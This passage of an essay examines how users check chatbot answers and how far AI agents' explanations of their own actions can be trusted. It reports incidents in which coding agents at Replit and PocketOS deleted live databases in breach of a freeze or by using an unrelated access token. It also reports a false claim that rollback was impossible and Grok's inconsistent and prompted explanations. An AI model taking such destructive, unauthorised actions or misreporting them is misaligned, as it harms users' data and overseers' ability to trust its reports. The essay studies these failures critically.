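| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, such as "may be" | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
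| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web link (rougher adjustment for the chatbot) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Hedges made little difference overall, a weaker result than laboratory studies found for first-person hedges, but the software counted even faint hedges. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedged answers drew slightly more checks (1.08) and fewer challenges (0.86). A question about a deleted folder would probably count as such a request, so hedging the answer might lead some users to ask a question instead of objecting.

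The closest thing in the data to a source label is a phrase like "research suggests", which mentions a source but gives the user nothing to open. The software found such phrases in 31.9% of answers and web links in only 1.33%. Correcting for the software's errors lowers the ratio of phrases to links from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The label "Based on the transcript" would belong with these phrases unless the interface linked it to the transcript. Links were associated with much more scrutiny than mentions of sources were, but this doesn't show that links cause scrutiny. People who already doubt an answer ask for links, so the doubt may have come first.

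The features of an answer are weak predictors of what the user will do next. A model that used only those features to predict the user's reply scored 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. One that used the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592.

The data also offer limited evidence of how people respond to a chatbot's defence of itself. After checking one answer, users accepted the chatbot's response in 43.8% of their next messages and checked or challenged again in 39.3%. After accepting a response, they checked or challenged in only 18.3% of their next messages. Most of this difference arises because some conversations are argumentative throughout. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, about four-fifths of the extra repeat checking remained.

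### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what people believe or what they do in another window. Suppose the owner of the survey data doubts the agent's explanation, opens the tool log, restores a backup and types "ok, now run the tests". That reply counts as accepting the explanation. Typing "are you sure?" would count as checking it, although the user would be asking the same model whose explanation is in doubt. Users who read the explanation and never reply aren't in the data.

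Surveys can reveal some of this hidden checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. Pyae found almost no correlation between trust and checking (r = 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17), although researchers often assume that people check less as they trust more. Pyae argues that checking is a routine, like proofreading.

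The correlation is weaker support for this than it looks. Each attitude was measured with a single question. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, so a small effect in the expected direction is quite possible. The experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, which recorded actual browsing, did find that people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

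The simple percentages are better evidence. About 67% of people said they double-checked, while only 16% said they didn't generally trust the answers, so at least half of the sample said they checked but didn't express distrust. People probably overstate how much they check, as participants in the medical experiment seem to have done. Still, if users who trust the answers also check them, a source label could work without lowering trust, by telling people who are willing to check where to look.

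Users who verify chatbots' output may not do the same for chatbots' explanations of themselves. Pyae's respondents most often said they always verified facts (68%), numbers (52%) and work-related output (48%). Users who ask "Why did you delete that?" may not see the answer as a factual claim that needs verifying.

### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

Reported incidents show what people did with a chatbot's explanation of itself when a lot depended on it. News outlets cover them because something went wrong, and often because the chatbot said something quotable about it. Cases where a user quietly accepts a false explanation for a moved file don't get covered, so we can't use news reports to estimate how often agents fail or mislead.

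In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been building an app with Replit's coding agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025).

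In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

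Analytics India Magazine repeated the agent's false claim as fact, telling readers that the deletion was irreversible and that "the AI's own logs" confirmed this. These "logs" were apparently screenshots of the agent's replies, not a tool log, so they couldn't confirm its claim.

Other outlets wrote that the agent had lied. According to Fortune, Lemkin himself thought it might have made the answer up or might not have known about the rollback. The published material doesn't show which account is right. Lemkin didn't post his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, so it is hard to tell how far his questions shaped the agent's answers. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had asked the agent to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team.

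Whether a source label would have helped is conjecture. A label on the motive ("that I panicked is my inference") would have made the story less colourful but wouldn't have recovered any data. The harmful statement was the one about the rollback, where a useful label would have been something like "I haven't tried a rollback or read the documentation on it", if that was true. Lemkin would then have had a reason to try a rollback straight away. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

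A visible log might have helped more. If the agent had never attempted a rollback, the log would have had no entry for one, and an interface could have put a restore button beside the deletion. But a rollback also discards the "AI conversation context", according to the documentation that The Stack quotes. If a user restored the project before asking for an explanation, the agent might no longer have a record of the deletion. The log would therefore need to be stored where a rollback wouldn't erase it.

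The episode didn't put Lemkin off. SFist (2025) reported later that month that he was still using Replit, after what he called "mega improvements".

### Grok on its own suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and users asked Grok why. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok said in one reply that it was suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In other replies it cited technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or wrong answers that users had flagged. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason.

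Strictly speaking, these replies go beyond self-explanation, because the suspension was X's decision. Even a complete record of Grok's own posts would not have shown which of them, if any, had triggered it. Reporters still quoted Grok's theories. A caption in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* says Grok clarified that the claim of a suspension was false, although the article itself reports that the suspension happened.

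Readers might not have mistaken Grok's replies for inside information if it had said, "I have no record of X's reasons, and I'm going by what users have posted." This assumes that Grok was relying on users' posts, which is a guess, as is the readers' reaction. A visible log of any searches Grok ran could have shown where the theory about Gaza came from, but only X could say whether the theory was right. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, so his explanation needed checking too.

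### An apology written on request

A few months later, news outlets used Grok's words in place of a statement from its developer, xAI. Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December 2025, and an apology then appeared on its account. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explains that xAI hadn't posted the apology and that a user had asked Grok for it.

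*No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* quotes the request for "a heartfelt apology note". Within 24 hours, Grok had also produced a defiant statement in response to an opposite request. The London Economic reports that Grok also wrote the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks when someone asked for it.

The remorseful version spread most widely. The Arizona Daily Star reported that xAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment, and then that its chatbot had posted an apology. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted Grok's post that "we" had found lapses in the safeguards and were urgently fixing them. X published its official response on the same day as that article. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), the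 response blamed users, offered no apology for how Grok worked and announced no fixes. Readers of the earlier stories could easily have believed that the company had accepted responsibility.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argues that language models never admit to anything, because they only produce plausible text in response to a prompt. That is a good rule for apologies and promises about company policy, but it goes too far for self-explanations in general, because a model with an intact log in its context window can accurately report that it deleted a folder.

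The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated Techdirt's point more precisely, on a small scale, by opening new conversations with ChatGPT and asking it to account for advice it had never given, such as hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained where its judgement had gone wrong. It did the same for a believable mistake about when to plant radishes, saying that it had given timing better suited to tomatoes. Each conversation contained only the user's accusation, with no earlier advice to remember. So a specific, sensible reason isn't evidence that the model has consulted anything.

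This is also conjecture, but the wording of a label may matter more here than any interface. Reporters quoted Grok's sentences without the request that had produced them, and they would have left out a standing notice or a log too. If the reply itself had said "A user asked me to write this apology, and I can't speak for xAI", reporters could have quoted that as well, though an editor looking for a headline could still have cut it.

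### A confession "on the record"

The best-documented case from 2026 involves PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to the hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account called *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

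Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, hadn't read Railway's documentation, hadn't been asked to delete anything, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The session's log could confirm or refute that confession's claims about what happened, such as whether the agent opened the documentation and whether anyone had requested a deletion. The guess about the test environment is a plausible claim about why the agent acted as it did, but it may well be a reconstruction.

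The confession also left out much of what made the deletion so damaging. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to the whole account and that the programming interface carried out deletions immediately, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. The confession didn't mislead Crane on this point, since most of his post criticises Railway and Cursor. But a reader who saw only the confession would have learned that the agent was reckless without learning about the token.

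Press outlets varied widely in how they treated the agent's account. Live Science used the agent's own line as its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, wrote that Cursor "swore" when Crane asked about the deletion. The agent's reply opens with a profane command never to guess, but the command is in quotation marks, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* takes it to be an instruction the agent had received. Gizmodo also doubted that a chatbot involved in a serious mistake could accurately assign blame for it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* came closest to labelling the source, telling readers to be sceptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them.

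If the agent had written "your project rules tell me never to guess", ICAEW would probably not have reported that the agent swore. If the agent had added "the log gives no reason, so this is my inference", Crane might have been slower to call the explanation a confession, though he was angry, had customers without bookings, and may well have posted it anyway. Both are conjectures. A visible log would almost certainly not have saved the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and according to ICAEW, Crane was watching and could do nothing. Publishing the full log with the confession might at least have let outsiders check whether the agent had ever opened Railway's documentation.
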